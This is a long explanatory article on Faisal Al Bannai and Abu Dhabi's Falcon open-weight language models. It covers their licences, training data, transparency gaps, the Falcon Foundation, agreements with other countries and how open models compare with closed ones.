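# Faisal Al Bannai's public case for open-source AI releases

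## Who Faisal Al Bannai is and what an open AI release involves

Faisal Al Bannai is an Emirati businessman and government official. He heads the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body whose research institute builds Falcon, a family of large language models. A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their best models but keep the models private. Al Bannai's institute has released Falcon models online since 2023 for anyone to download, and he has defended that choice in interviews and at conferences. In *Man on a Mission*, a profile in the October 2024 issue of the magazine Inc. Arabia, he told the journalist Aby Sam Thomas that AI "should not be controlled by the few".

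People who study AI policy disagree about open AI releases. These releases spread the technology beyond a handful of companies, but also make it available to people the developer cannot supervise. Much of the disagreement depends on what the developer releases, which varies considerably from one "open" model to the next.

### Career and offices

Al Bannai studied finance at Boston University and then shipping, trade and finance at City University in the UK. In 1997 he founded Axiom Telecom, a mobile phone distributor that grew to a turnover of about 2.5 billion dollars a year. In 2014 he launched a cybersecurity company, DarkMatter, which Thomas describes as a 400-million-dollar enterprise under his leadership. When the UAE set up the defence and technology group EDGE in 2019, he became its first chief executive and merged more than 25 entities into it. He took charge of ATRC at its launch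 in 2020.

In April 2024 the UAE's President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, made him an adviser on strategic research and advanced technology, with the rank of minister. According to EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai* (2025), an official biography, he had by July 2025 moved from chief executive to chairman of EDGE, and he also sat on the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. (DarkMatter does not appear in that biography.)

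He was still presidential adviser and secretary general of ATRC in October 2026, when he commented on new Falcon models in Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), an Arabic report from the state news agency WAM. He probably still chairs EDGE Group too. Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai, Chairman, EDGE Group* (2026) lists him as chairman on 1 June, and no report of a successor has turned up. Al Bayan's *فيصل البناي* (2026), a September statement about technology ties with Germany, gives only his other two titles, but EDGE had little to do with its subject.

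### ATRC and the bodies under it

ATRC handles policy and governance, and three organisations under it do the other work. Thomas describes how a project is supposed to pass between them. ASPIRE, the programme manager, asks possible clients in fields such as healthcare and aerospace what problems they have. It takes a problem to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which had about 1,200 researchers in 2024, and TII proposes a solution with a timetable and a budget. If the client approves, ASPIRE funds the research and checks its progress on the client's behalf. VentureOne then tries to make money from the result by licensing it to an existing company or creating a new one.

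VentureOne launched one of those new companies, AI71, in November 2023 to sell specialised products built on Falcon, including a healthcare system called RAZI71 and a call-centre agent called MIRA71.

The state paid for Falcon. TIME's 2024 profile of Al Bannai reported that ATRC spent "millions of dollars" on the models in 2023, but gave no closer figure. ATRC hopes for a return. When it released Falcon 40B in May 2023, VentureOne offered to back viable ideas from people who used the model, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). The 2024 programme on the World Governments Summit's *H.E. Faisal AlBannai* page also lists him as chairman of AI71, so at that point he ran both the government body that gave Falcon away and a company that sold products based on it. He therefore has a stake in the releases he argues for, though that is no reason to dismiss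 his arguments.

### What a developer can publish

Suppose a health ministry wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes and draft letters for patients leaving hospital. It can pay for a closed model, which runs on the owner's computers and which the ministry reaches over the internet. Or it can download an open-weight model and run it on computers of its own. (The example is invented, but not far-fetched: TIME reported that the UAE's healthcare system was adopting a version of Falcon.)

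The ministry would download the model's weights, which are a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly uses the model to predict the next word or part of a word in a stretch of text, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Falcon 40B has 40 billion of these numbers, which engineers also call parameters. To write a summary, the computer turns the doctor's note into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and gets a probability for every possible next word. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

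Anyone who has the weights and some fairly simple software to run them has the working model. The ministry could also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a few thousand ministry letters until it wrote in the house style. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, somebody with the weights can also try to train the refusals away.

A developer may also publish the code used to prepare the text and train the model. The ministry does not need this code to produce summaries, but a university or a rival laboratory might want it because it shows how the developer built the model and lets others reuse the method.

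The ministry might also want the training data, to check how much medical Arabic the model learned from, whether the text included private patient records, and whether the model had already seen the questions in the medical exam it later did well on. The weights are little help with this, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the original text from them. With the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, an outsider could also rebuild the model from scratch.

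The licence determines what a user may legally do with the model. Falcon 40B came with the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows free commercial use, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Other licences forbid particular uses or set conditions on sharing the model. The ministry would need to check, for instance, whether a contractor could charge for a service built on the model, or whether the ministry could share its fine-tuned version with hospitals abroad.

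"Open-weight" means only that anyone may download the weights. "Open-source AI", in the strict sense, also requires the code, the information about data and the licence that people need to study, change and share the model. Al Bannai and most of the journalists who write about him use "open source" more loosely, to describe Falcon's open weights.

OSAI Index's *Falcon* shows the difference. It is an entry in a Dutch-supported index that checks models against 14 criteria, and it covers the largest version of Falcon-H1, which TII released in May 2025. The reviewers found the weights available and the hardware described in a paper. They found only a small sample of the main training data, no training code, and a licence they class as "not an open license". The finding on data relies on TII's description of the first Falcon models, so it is weaker evidence about this one. The ministry could therefore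 run and adapt Falcon-H1, but it could not fully inspect the model's training data.

### The ministry's choice

With the closed model, the ministry's software sends each doctor's note to the provider, whose computers process it and return a summary. A contract can forbid the provider to store the notes or train on them, but the provider's machines normally have to handle the text in readable form, so the ministry has to trust the provider to keep its word. With the open-weight model, the notes can stay on the ministry's own network, but the ministry then has to keep intruders out by itself, which it may not do well. It could also run the weights on computers rented from a cloud company, but it would then have to trust that company instead.

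Al Bannai told TIME that the UAE had an advantage in its willingness to use private data, including hospital records, to train future proprietary models for government and business clients. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said. Such a model could be built on Falcon and still be closed. If the ministry bought a finished health product from AI71, it would need to ask the same questions about its patients' data as it would ask any other supplier.

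Open and closed models also differ in who controls changes. The provider of a closed model decides when to update it, so a summary that the ministry's doctors checked in March may come out differently in June. Providers often keep older versions running for a while, and some offer fine-tuning as a paid service, but they set the terms. A downloaded model stays the same until the ministry changes it. That makes it easier to test, but to get the fixes in a better version from TII, the ministry has to install it and run all its checks again.

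The provider of a closed model can also withdraw it altogether by retiring the model, closing the ministry's account, or ending service to the country because the provider's own government orders it to. TII can stop publishing new versions of Falcon, attach stricter terms to them, or go to court over a breach of the licence, but it cannot switch off a copy already on the ministry's computers. For the ministry, this is probably the strongest attraction of open weights. It also worries critics of open release, because a developer cannot recall a published model from criminals who are using it.

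Finally, open and closed models differ in how the ministry pays for computing. The provider of a closed model buys the chips and charges the ministry for what it uses. An open-weight model may cost nothing to download, but the ministry must buy or rent the machines and hire people to maintain them. In a common format each weight takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on one good graphics card. Falcon 40B needs 80 gigabytes, the entire memory of a typical data-centre chip of 2023. A model with 180 billion weights needs 360 gigabytes, or at least five such chips, just to hold its weights. Engineers can reduce these figures by storing the weights less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. Since the machines cost money even when idle, a ministry with a few hundred notes a week might well find the closed model cheaper.

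### The Falcon releases

Most Falcon models since 2023 have been small enough to run on a modest budget. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that Falcon 3 could run on a laptop.

| Release | Date | Size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion |
| Falcon 2 | Spring 2024 | 11 billion |
| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7 billion |
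| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1 to 10 billion |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | 7 billion |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | up to 34 billion |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion |
| Falcon Perception | Spring 2026 | 0.6 billion |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion |
| Falcon-ASR | October 2026 | 1.6 billion |

The largest model in the table, Falcon 180B (Arab News, *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model*), is also one of the oldest. In 2024 Al Bannai told TIME that the aim was now to get better performance with less, and to handle material other than text. He also said he was working on a larger model to compete with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best. No model in the table released since that interview has more than 34 billion parameters.

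We should check what "release" means for the last two entries, Falcon-Emirati (which handles the Emirati dialect) and Falcon-ASR (which turns speech into text). Al Bayan reported that users would reach Falcon-Emirati through Falcon Chat, an online service, and did not mention a download of the weights. If the chat service is the only way to use the model, our ministry would be in much the same position as with any closed model.

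### Where his views are on record

Readers have to piece together Al Bannai's case for open release from short interviews and prepared statements. The interviews are the best evidence, because a journalist can ask him to explain himself. Reuters, Bloomberg, AFP, TIME and Inc. Arabia have all interviewed him. But published interviews can mix his words with the journalist's. TIME reports his view that countries need a good open-source alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players", but quotes only the last six words. Thomas quotes him at greater length, in an admiring profile that never mentions the possible dangers of open models.

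He also had two fifteen-minute sessions on stage with CNN journalists at the 2024 World Governments Summit in Dubai, according to the summit's programme. Sessions this short, at an event run by his own country's government, leave little room for hard questions, though live answers can still be revealing.

Press-release quotations are the most plentiful source for Al Bannai's views and the least informative. In Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026), he calls the model a reflection of the UAE's commitment to "open and responsible AI", without explaining what makes it responsible. His statement on Falcon-Emirati in Al Bayan is about language, culture and the freedom that comes from having such technology at home, and does not mention openness. Press officers often draft such quotations for an official to approve, so they are weaker evidence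 than the interviews of how Al Bannai himself reasons, though they are a fair guide to ATRC's public position on a given date.

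## The 2023 Falcon releases and the reasons given for them

### How TII built the models

TII's engineers started work on Falcon's software in August 2022 and began training the models that December. They took most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team cleaned it. They blocked adult sites, extracted the main text of each page and kept the pages in the right language, about half of them for English. They then removed pages that were repetitive or of unusual length, followed by duplicates. About 12% of the original pages remained. The team called the result RefinedWeb, and its English part contained roughly 5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

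RefinedWeb supplied 84% of the planned training mix, including 8% in European languages other than English. Books, online conversations, computer code and technical writing made up the rest. Arabic is not a category in the mix, which is perhaps surprising for an Emirati model. Microsoft's catalogue entry *tiiuae-falcon-40b* lists Falcon 40B's main languages as English, German, Spanish and French.

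TII trained Falcon 40B on 1 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for two months. It trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud and about 15 times as much computation. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in March 2024 that the team had 25 computer scientists and that training the larger model cost several million dollars.

Falcon 40B overtook Meta's LLaMA in May 2023 to top a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. Falcon 180B ranked first there among open pre-trained models that autumn. Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. Their own results are more mixed. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, Falcon 180B scored 70.6, against 68.9 for Meta's LLaMA-2, a model less than half its size.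 On a test of writing short programs, it scored 35.4, while GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 and GPT-4 scored 67. Falcon 180B was probably the best open model at the time, but it was well short of the best closed model.

### Community, credibility and talent

When Falcon 40B came out, Al Bannai told Reuters, "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI." Warner's *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* quotes his statement about "enabling researchers and entrepreneurs to come up with the most innovative use cases". ATRC committed some resources to this, since VentureOne's offer to back good ideas included free computing power.

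The TII researchers gave a longer argument in their paper, writing that exchanging ideas speeds up technical and economic progress, and that a larger and more varied community could help make language models safer and more reliable. The safety argument comes from the researchers, though Al Bannai may well agree with it.

A different reason appeared in 2024, when TIME reported that Al Bannai had reasoned that releasing the models would bolster the UAE's credibility and attract talent if they were as good as internal tests suggested. Perrigo reports similar reasoning about Falcon 180B, that the boost to the country's reputation would be all the return the government needed. Both accounts are journalists' paraphrases, written after the releases had succeeded. Al Bannai himself said that before Falcon "we were not on the map".

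This second reason is a national interest, but it seems compatible with a sincere concern for the community, because a government that wants the respect of AI researchers has to give them something they value. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Perrigo that within about a day of the release, people there knew that the UAE could train models and that it shared them and published research "which benefits all". The national interest explains why Abu Dhabi would spend millions on something and give it away, which makes the first reason easier to believe than it would be alone.

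But the national interest also limits how much openness we should expect. According to TIME, the decision to release the models openly depended on their being good. A developer who cared only about the community might also publish a mediocre model, along with the training data and code, which do little for a leaderboard position. The national interest may also fade, because another release adds less to the UAE's reputation once everyone knows that it can train language models. We can't tell from either of Al Bannai's reasons what he would do then.

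TIME wrote of the plan, "It worked", but its evidence is about reputation. Neither article gives figures on people who moved to Abu Dhabi because of Falcon.

### From royalties to the current licence

The government probably wanted more than reputation from Falcon, because TII first tried to charge for it. On 25 May 2023 ATRC announced that Falcon 40B was available for research and commercial use, and contrasted it with models restricted to non-commercial use. But the original licence required anyone who expected revenue from Falcon to apply for permission in writing (TII, 2023). The default royalty was 10% of revenue from Falcon above $1 million a year, so a company that earned $3 million from it in a year would have owed $200,000. The terms also covered any new model trained on Falcon's outputs.

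Six days after the announcement, TII moved Falcon 40B to the Apache 2.0 licence, which required no royalty or application and had no list of forbidden uses. In a press release, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), the institute attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". The change fits the reputation argument fairly well, since a royalty would have discouraged some of the developers TII hoped to impress.

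Falcon 180B, released in September, came with new restrictions. TII (2023) charged nothing for ordinary use but required a separate agreement for "hosting use", which means selling others shared access to the model so they can run or fine-tune it over the internet. This restriction was aimed at cloud providers. TII explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company could still build Falcon 180B into a product, sell that product, and run it on rented machines.

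In Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), Alek Tarkowski described the release as "openwashing", meaning that a company advertises a model as open but restricts it through the licence. He had some sympathy for rules against harmful uses, which may reduce the risks of sharing a model, but was more critical of the hosting clause. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was already offering it to customers, so he inferred that the clause might protect Amazon from competitors. He acknowledged that none of the partnership's terms were public.

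TII dropped the hosting clause for Falcon 2 in May 2024 but kept an acceptable use policy. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) calls the resulting licence "permissive". In December 2024 TII (2024) wrote a similar general licence that it can apply to any model it chooses. This licence was still on the institute's terms page in March 2026. The general licence allows free commercial use but requires users to credit TII in public statements about models they build from Falcon.

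TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm people, or "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The last prohibition is broad enough that a newspaper might violate it by using Falcon to help draft a scathing editorial about a minister. Although the copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", TII can change the policy, and therefore the permitted uses, whenever it likes, and users must keep checking for a new version. Falcon 40B, released in 2023 under Apache 2.0, has no such condition, so it is more open in this respect than its successors.

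### AI71 and the private data

When ATRC launched its company AI71 in November 2023, Al Bannai explained how ATRC meant to combine free models with a business. In AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise*, he describes AI71's work as "the deliberate commercialisation of our AI models" and says that ATRC is making "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models". Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* called this a hybrid business model. The general Falcon model is free to everyone, and AI71 sells versions trained further on specialised data, including government data. Its first products included LAW71 for lawyers and ASK71 for education. The arrangement was still in place when Amazon (2025) announced a partnership with TII and AI71, distinguishing TII's Falcon models from AI71's "tailored enterprise products".

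A closed product from AI71 is consistent with Al Bannai's case for open releases, because he was not arguing that every model should be open. At the launch he said that people needed options, "whether opting for a proprietary model or not", and that some would be more comfortable sharing data than others.

His remarks about data are harder to reconcile. In The National's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*, he calls the data held by the country and its large organisations "the fuel in the AI era". He also says AI71 will "bring back control to the owner of the data", and that its clients will control the models. It is clear enough who owns a company's sales records, but the owner of a hospital record could be the hospital, the state or the patient, and he does not say which in his published remarks.

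He was more direct with TIME a few months later, saying "We can all scrape data from public sources" and then calling private data "the real jewel". RefinedWeb consists of scraped public data, so by his ranking ATRC gives away models trained mostly on the less valuable data. It plans to keep its models closed when they are trained on records from hospitals and state-backed industries.

This is a little unfair to Falcon. Anyone can scrape the web, but very few people can clean 5 trillion tokens and pay for 4,096 chips. Patient privacy is also a good reason not to publish a model trained on hospital records. Large models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and a stranger with the weights could try to extract a patient's details. As TIME reports it, though, Al Bannai was talking about the UAE's competitive advantage, not privacy.

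Some of Falcon is available only on closed terms. TII runs a Falcon mobile app. Under the app's November 2025 terms, TII owns the outputs, may suspend a user's access without notice, and forbids using the app to build competing services. People who download the weights avoid these terms, but most phone users will not do that.

Al Bannai's promise of "perpetually" open models is fairly secure for the models already published. Their licences cannot be revoked, and TII's *falcon-180B* download page was still up in August 2026, though users had to accept the licence first. For future models the public has only his word, and he did not specify a size, a date or a licence. ATRC could publish one small Falcon a year, keep its best model private, and still say that it had kept the promise.

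### The claim of transparency

Supporters of open models often say that openness lets outsiders see how a system works. Ebtesam Almazrouei, a director at TII and the first-named author of the Falcon paper, made this argument for Falcon 40B, telling Warner that releasing the weights promoted transparency and accountability. In the same article, Al Bannai talked about access.

Warner also reported that Abu Dhabi had released Falcon's "source code", but TII's licences make Falcon available "in Object form only". Under the licences, object form covers trained models, while "source form" includes software source code and training datasets.

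Besides the weights, TII released 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the English collection, and two small models trained on that extract. The paper also details the training mix, settings and hardware, at a time when OpenAI and Google were disclosing very little about their best models. It describes the training software too, but TII did not release that software.

Later models do not seem to have gone further. The full review of Falcon-H1 in the September 2025 version of the OSAI Index adds detail to the findings mentioned earlier:

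| Criterion | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Data for the base model | Only a small sample available |
| Data for the chat model | Described in a preprint |
| Weights of the base model | Available |
| Weights of the chat model | Available |
| Training code | None found |
| Documentation of the code | None, as there was no code |
| Hardware | Described in a preprint |
| Preprint | Published |
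| Peer-reviewed paper | None found |
| Model card (a summary of the model and its tests) | Comprehensive |
| Datasheet (a standard description of the data) | None found |
| Packaged version | Found for an earlier Falcon |
| Online interface for programmers | None found |
| Licence | "Not an open license" |

The missing datasheet is a step backwards, since the 2023 paper had one in an appendix. The verdict on the licence is based on a link to Falcon 3, but the text of TII's general licence supports it. TII's licence restricts what people can use the software for, which the usual open-source definition does not allow.

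Another Abu Dhabi institute has gone much further, despite the cost of training models and the competition between developers. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. The university announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methods, and that the models and code were under Apache 2.0 (MBZUAI, 2026). IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said the release also included intermediate checkpoints, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Researchers can compare these copies of the weights from different stages of training to see when a model developed a particular ability or unwanted behaviour.

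IFM announced some parts of the release before publishing them. A day after the launch, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, a page for the largest model, offered the final weights but said that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* also said that data and code would be released for the smallest model. IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* listed the intermediate checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model as already out. IFM may have published the rest since. Even a partial version of this release gives researchers more to work with than they have for Falcon, and suggests that TII withholds its code and most of its data by choice.

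### What an outsider can check

Anyone with enough computing power can download Falcon's weights and measure what the model does. The health ministry from the earlier example could test it on a thousand doctors' notes, count the errors, and look for differences between male and female patients. A researcher could rerun TII's published tests or study the calculations inside the model. With a closed model, the ministry could still run most of its tests, but the researcher could not study the internal calculations.

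Finding out why the model behaves as it does is much harder. Suppose the researcher suspects that Falcon 180B did well on an exam because the questions were in its training text. She can search the 600 billion tokens that TII published, and finding the questions there would be good evidence. She would learn little from not finding them, because the extract covers at most 22% of the 2.7 trillion tokens of English web text that TII planned to use for this model. She could also write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops, but that would only be indirect evidence.

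She also cannot confirm that TII used the mix of text it reported, or that its filters removed what they were meant to. The closest she could come to repeating the work would be to train a small model on the published extract and compare it with TII's two small models.

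## The 2024 Falcon Foundation and the offer to other countries

In February 2024 ATRC began to offer Falcon to other governments. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai, TII announced the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support open-source AI, and ATRC signed agreements about Falcon with Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo.

### The foundation

The Technology Innovation Institute (2024), the founding member of the Falcon Foundation, pledged $300 million for open-source projects. The foundation was supposed to bring developers, universities and companies together to make decisions about Falcon, help adapt the models to particular industries, and provide "open computing resources" for research on them. In the press release, Al Bannai said that such initiatives steer AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility".

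He was more specific in a May interview in Gulf News' *UAE-based TII releases new Falcon AI model to challenge Meta, OpenAI*, saying that the foundation would have a charter to ensure that Falcon "will stay forever open-source". Falcon's development was to move to the foundation, which ATRC had modelled on the Linux Foundation, the non-profit behind Linux. Rival companies maintain Linux together, and the free operating system runs a large share of the world's servers.

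A charter would have strengthened his earlier promise of "perpetually" open models. The comparison with Linux is weaker when it comes to how people improve the product. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can submit a few lines of code to correct it, and they may appear in the next version. If she finds a fault in Falcon, she can fine-tune her own copy, but she can't send TII a small correction to the weights and expect it to fit the next model. TII's engineers would have to use her data or method in their own training run. She also lacks their training code and most of their data. Al Bannai told Thomas that ATRC had opened Falcon "so that we get more people to collaborate on building it", but in practice outsiders mostly build separately on top of it.

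*Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, a Middle East AI News analysis from the week of the launch, cited Abu Dhabi's money and its connections with other governments as reasons for hope. It also warned that Falcon would need support from large technology suppliers and that high leaderboard rankings "come and go".

No grant, funded project or spending figure from the foundation has turned up. It may have paid for work without announcing it, but it was meant to attract outside developers, so it had little reason to keep its spending secret. In November 2024, TII's managers still spoke of working with the foundation. Technology Innovation Institute's *Middle East's Leading AI Powerhouse TII Launches Two New AI Models* (2025), a press release issued six months later, does not mention it. The release describes one charitable project, an advice system for farmers called AgriLLM, as a partnership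 with the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation.

### The three agreements

All three agreements are memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend without binding them to do it. Under its memorandum, Serbia would support the adoption of Falcon and encourage Serbian organisations to join the foundation (Advanced Technology Research Council, 2024). São Paulo agreed to "explore and drive" adoption (Advanced Technology Research Council, 2024), as did Uzbekistan in an agreement announced two days later (Advanced Technology Research Council, 2024). The announcements contain no prices, deadlines or named services. TIME wrote that the three had made deals "to use its models", which is somewhat stronger than the published terms.

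Serbia had the clearest plan. In Telegraf.rs' *Brnabic meets with UAE's minister for artificial intelligence*, Ana Brnabić, then prime minister, says Serbian researchers will be able to use Falcon and "add data sets for the Serbian language". Two years later the government started its own national model. UNDP's *Cooperation Protocol on the Development of a National Large Language Model* (2026) reports that on 29 April 2026 Serbia's Office for IT and eGovernment signed a protocol with 11 institutions and media organisations to develop it. The office's director, Mihailo Jovanović, who had signed the Falcon memorandum as a minister, said the project would keep Serbia "independent of foreign systems and technologies", with data stored in Kragujevac and training done on supercomputers in Serbia.

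UNDP does not mention Falcon. Jovanović spoke of "adapting" AI to Serbian, so Serbia's engineers may still start from the weights of Falcon or another open model, but he did not name one. Serbia's model was still in development in July, according to the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2026).

Uzbekistan also decided to build its own language model. In Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to develop national AI language model to preserve cultural identity* (2025), a speaker for the project gives the example of Amir Temur, the fourteenth-century conqueror, whom some countries remember as a hero and others as a villain. A national model would give "Uzbekistan's perspective". The country kept working with the UAE, but with partners outside ATRC. The office of the President of Uzbekistan reported that a meeting with three Emirati companies, Presight, AIQ and Khazna, and with MBZUAI produced agreements on language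 models for the energy sector and a large data centre in Tashkent.

We found nothing further about São Paulo in Portuguese or English, so we can't trace a public service in any of the three places to these agreements. Serbia and Uzbekistan do seem to share Al Bannai's worry about depending on foreign AI, and that worry may have led them to want more independence than a model from Abu Dhabi would give them.

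### His argument about control

Al Bannai set out the argument most fully in a prepared statement for the Open-Source AI Summit, which TII held in Abu Dhabi on 26 and 27 November 2024 for more than 300 people. The BrandBerries' *Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute Inaugurates Open-Source AI Summit* (2024) prints the statement in full. He says there are "two critical choices". One is to use a closed model. The company that owns it controls both the model and the data users give it, and "Innovation begins and ends with them." The other is to use an open model, which anyone anywhere can build on. He argues that AI will be part of the fabric of society, so "countries, companies, and individuals need to decide who controls it".

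Al Bannai had explained the principle behind this in the Inc. Arabia interview the previous month. He told Thomas that AI should not be controlled by the few because "unlike other things" it is something the whole world should be able to use. He did not explain how AI differs from other things. Vaccines and computer chips are also useful to everyone and made by a few companies, and most governments accept that arrangement, though sometimes reluctantly.

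His point about data holds for a ministry that runs the model on its own computers, but less well for one that uses Falcon models through Amazon's cloud service.

Al Bannai overstates his point about innovation. Many businesses build products on closed models, although they are at a disadvantage because the owners set limits and can change them.

His conclusion leaves open what "control" means. If the health ministry from the earlier example downloads Falcon, it controls its own copy, but TII decides what goes into the next version, and the patient whose discharge letter the model drafts has no control over either. Al Bannai includes individuals among those who need to decide, but an individual patient gains from the ministry's choice only if the ministry listens to patients.

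He never says who "the few" are. He told TIME about "the large players" and Gulf News about "the bigger guys", and the November statement refers only to "a company". No American firm is named in any of these remarks, although journalists often add Meta and OpenAI. TIME does mention OpenAI's GPT-4o, but as a competitor he wanted to match. Accusing the American companies as a group would also have been awkward, because researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind were on the programme of his institute's summit and both companies publish open models. The UAE also wanted American chips, and Arab News' *UAE launches Arabic language AI model as Gulf race gathers pace* (2025) reported that President Trump had just announced an agreement that could give the country access to some of the most advanced ones. That might explain some tact, but he has not given it as a reason.

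Hakim Hacid, the chief researcher at TII's AI centre, made much the same argument to a reporter at the summit. According to Combs's *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case*, he said that AI "shouldn't be controlled by a handful of people". He also said that "without compute you don't have AI at the end of the day", a difficulty that Al Bannai's statement leaves out.

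### Whether free weights help poorer countries

A government that downloads a model for nothing still has to pay for computers, engineers and text in its own language. TII's best answer to the first cost is Falcon-H1, which Al Bannai presented in May 2025 as "AI that works for everyone – not just the few". ("The few" here seem to be the people who can use AI, where in 2024 they were the people who controlled it.)

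Falcon-H1 comes in six versions, from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, the smallest needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and could run on a phone, while the largest needs about 68 gigabytes and a data-centre chip. Most language models are transformers, which store some information about every earlier token, so they need more memory as a document gets longer. Falcon-H1 saves some of that memory by combining the transformer method with a newer one called Mamba, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The Technology Innovation Institute, which developed Falcon-H1, says that each version beats other models twice its size. Even if that comparison is generous, a clinic with one ordinary computer could run a useful model.

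Small models of this kind already help people who have no data centre and little internet access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open software and picked a favourable case, but a closed model that runs only on its owner's servers could not have given a diagnosis offline.

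Language is harder. TII advertises that Falcon-H1 can support more than 100 languages thanks to its multilingual tokeniser, the part that cuts text into tokens. A good tokeniser lets a model read and write Uzbek letters efficiently, but the model also has to learn from a lot of Uzbek text to write the language well.

Falcon Arabic, which Al Bannai presented on the same day, shows how to add a language to an existing model. TII further trained its 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model on text by Arabic speakers, in both the formal language and regional dialects. The institute says the result matches models up to ten times as large. Other countries could use the same method with any open model. But TII had money, a large research staff and a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, and it still took two years after Falcon 40B to "finally" bring Arabic to Falcon, as Al Bannai put it.

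Uzbekistan has less to work with. The president's office has complained that ministries keep their data on different servers and in different formats, and the president has ordered them to merge 55 databases. In August 2025 the country had only a small cluster of AI chips, with a large one planned for 2026. Google has added Uzbek to its closed model, Gemini, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *Google Gemini officially introduces the Uzbek language on its AI platform*. A teacher in Samarkand can use Gemini without waiting for her government to train a model. If access is all that matters, the closed model may well serve her better for now.

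Ukraine is probably the best case for open weights in a country that is not rich. Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* explains that the country is adapting Gemma, Google's open model family, to Ukrainian. The telecom operator Kyivstar is funding and leading the work, and will hand the finished model to the state. Ukraine avoided the most expensive step, training a model from scratch, but still needed a large company to pay for the rest.

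A country can also rent an open model from a hosting company instead of buying its own hardware. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of a Hugging Face report, gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and $50 for Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. At 500 tokens per letter, a ministry could write 2,000 patient letters with a million tokens. GLM-5.2 also scored higher on one test of web design. The lower price is a large benefit for a poor country, but renting doesn't give it the control Al Bannai talks about, because the hosting company would process the patients' notes.

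Open release helps poorer countries, especially those that already have some engineers and a sponsor. Al Bannai's own projects add little evidence for or against this, because there is little record of what followed the 2024 agreements.

### Whether open models weaken the few

Hugging Face published *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds et al., 2026) on 30 November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the report found that the leading open models reach the scores of closed ones two to five months later, on a leaderboard that combines several tests. If closed models were years ahead, Al Bannai's "two critical choices" would amount to one for a government that wanted the best AI.

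Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but others get similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December. All of these comparisons use models that the public can test, so they exclude any stronger model that a company has not released.

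Closed models still lead, taking the top four places on the index that Mozilla used for 1 September 2026, with open models in the next four. But a ministry that chose an open model would be only about four months behind, and might never notice the difference when using it to write discharge letters.

Most of the companies closing the gap are Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Developers have built over 170,000 models on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. By Raschka's count, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi.

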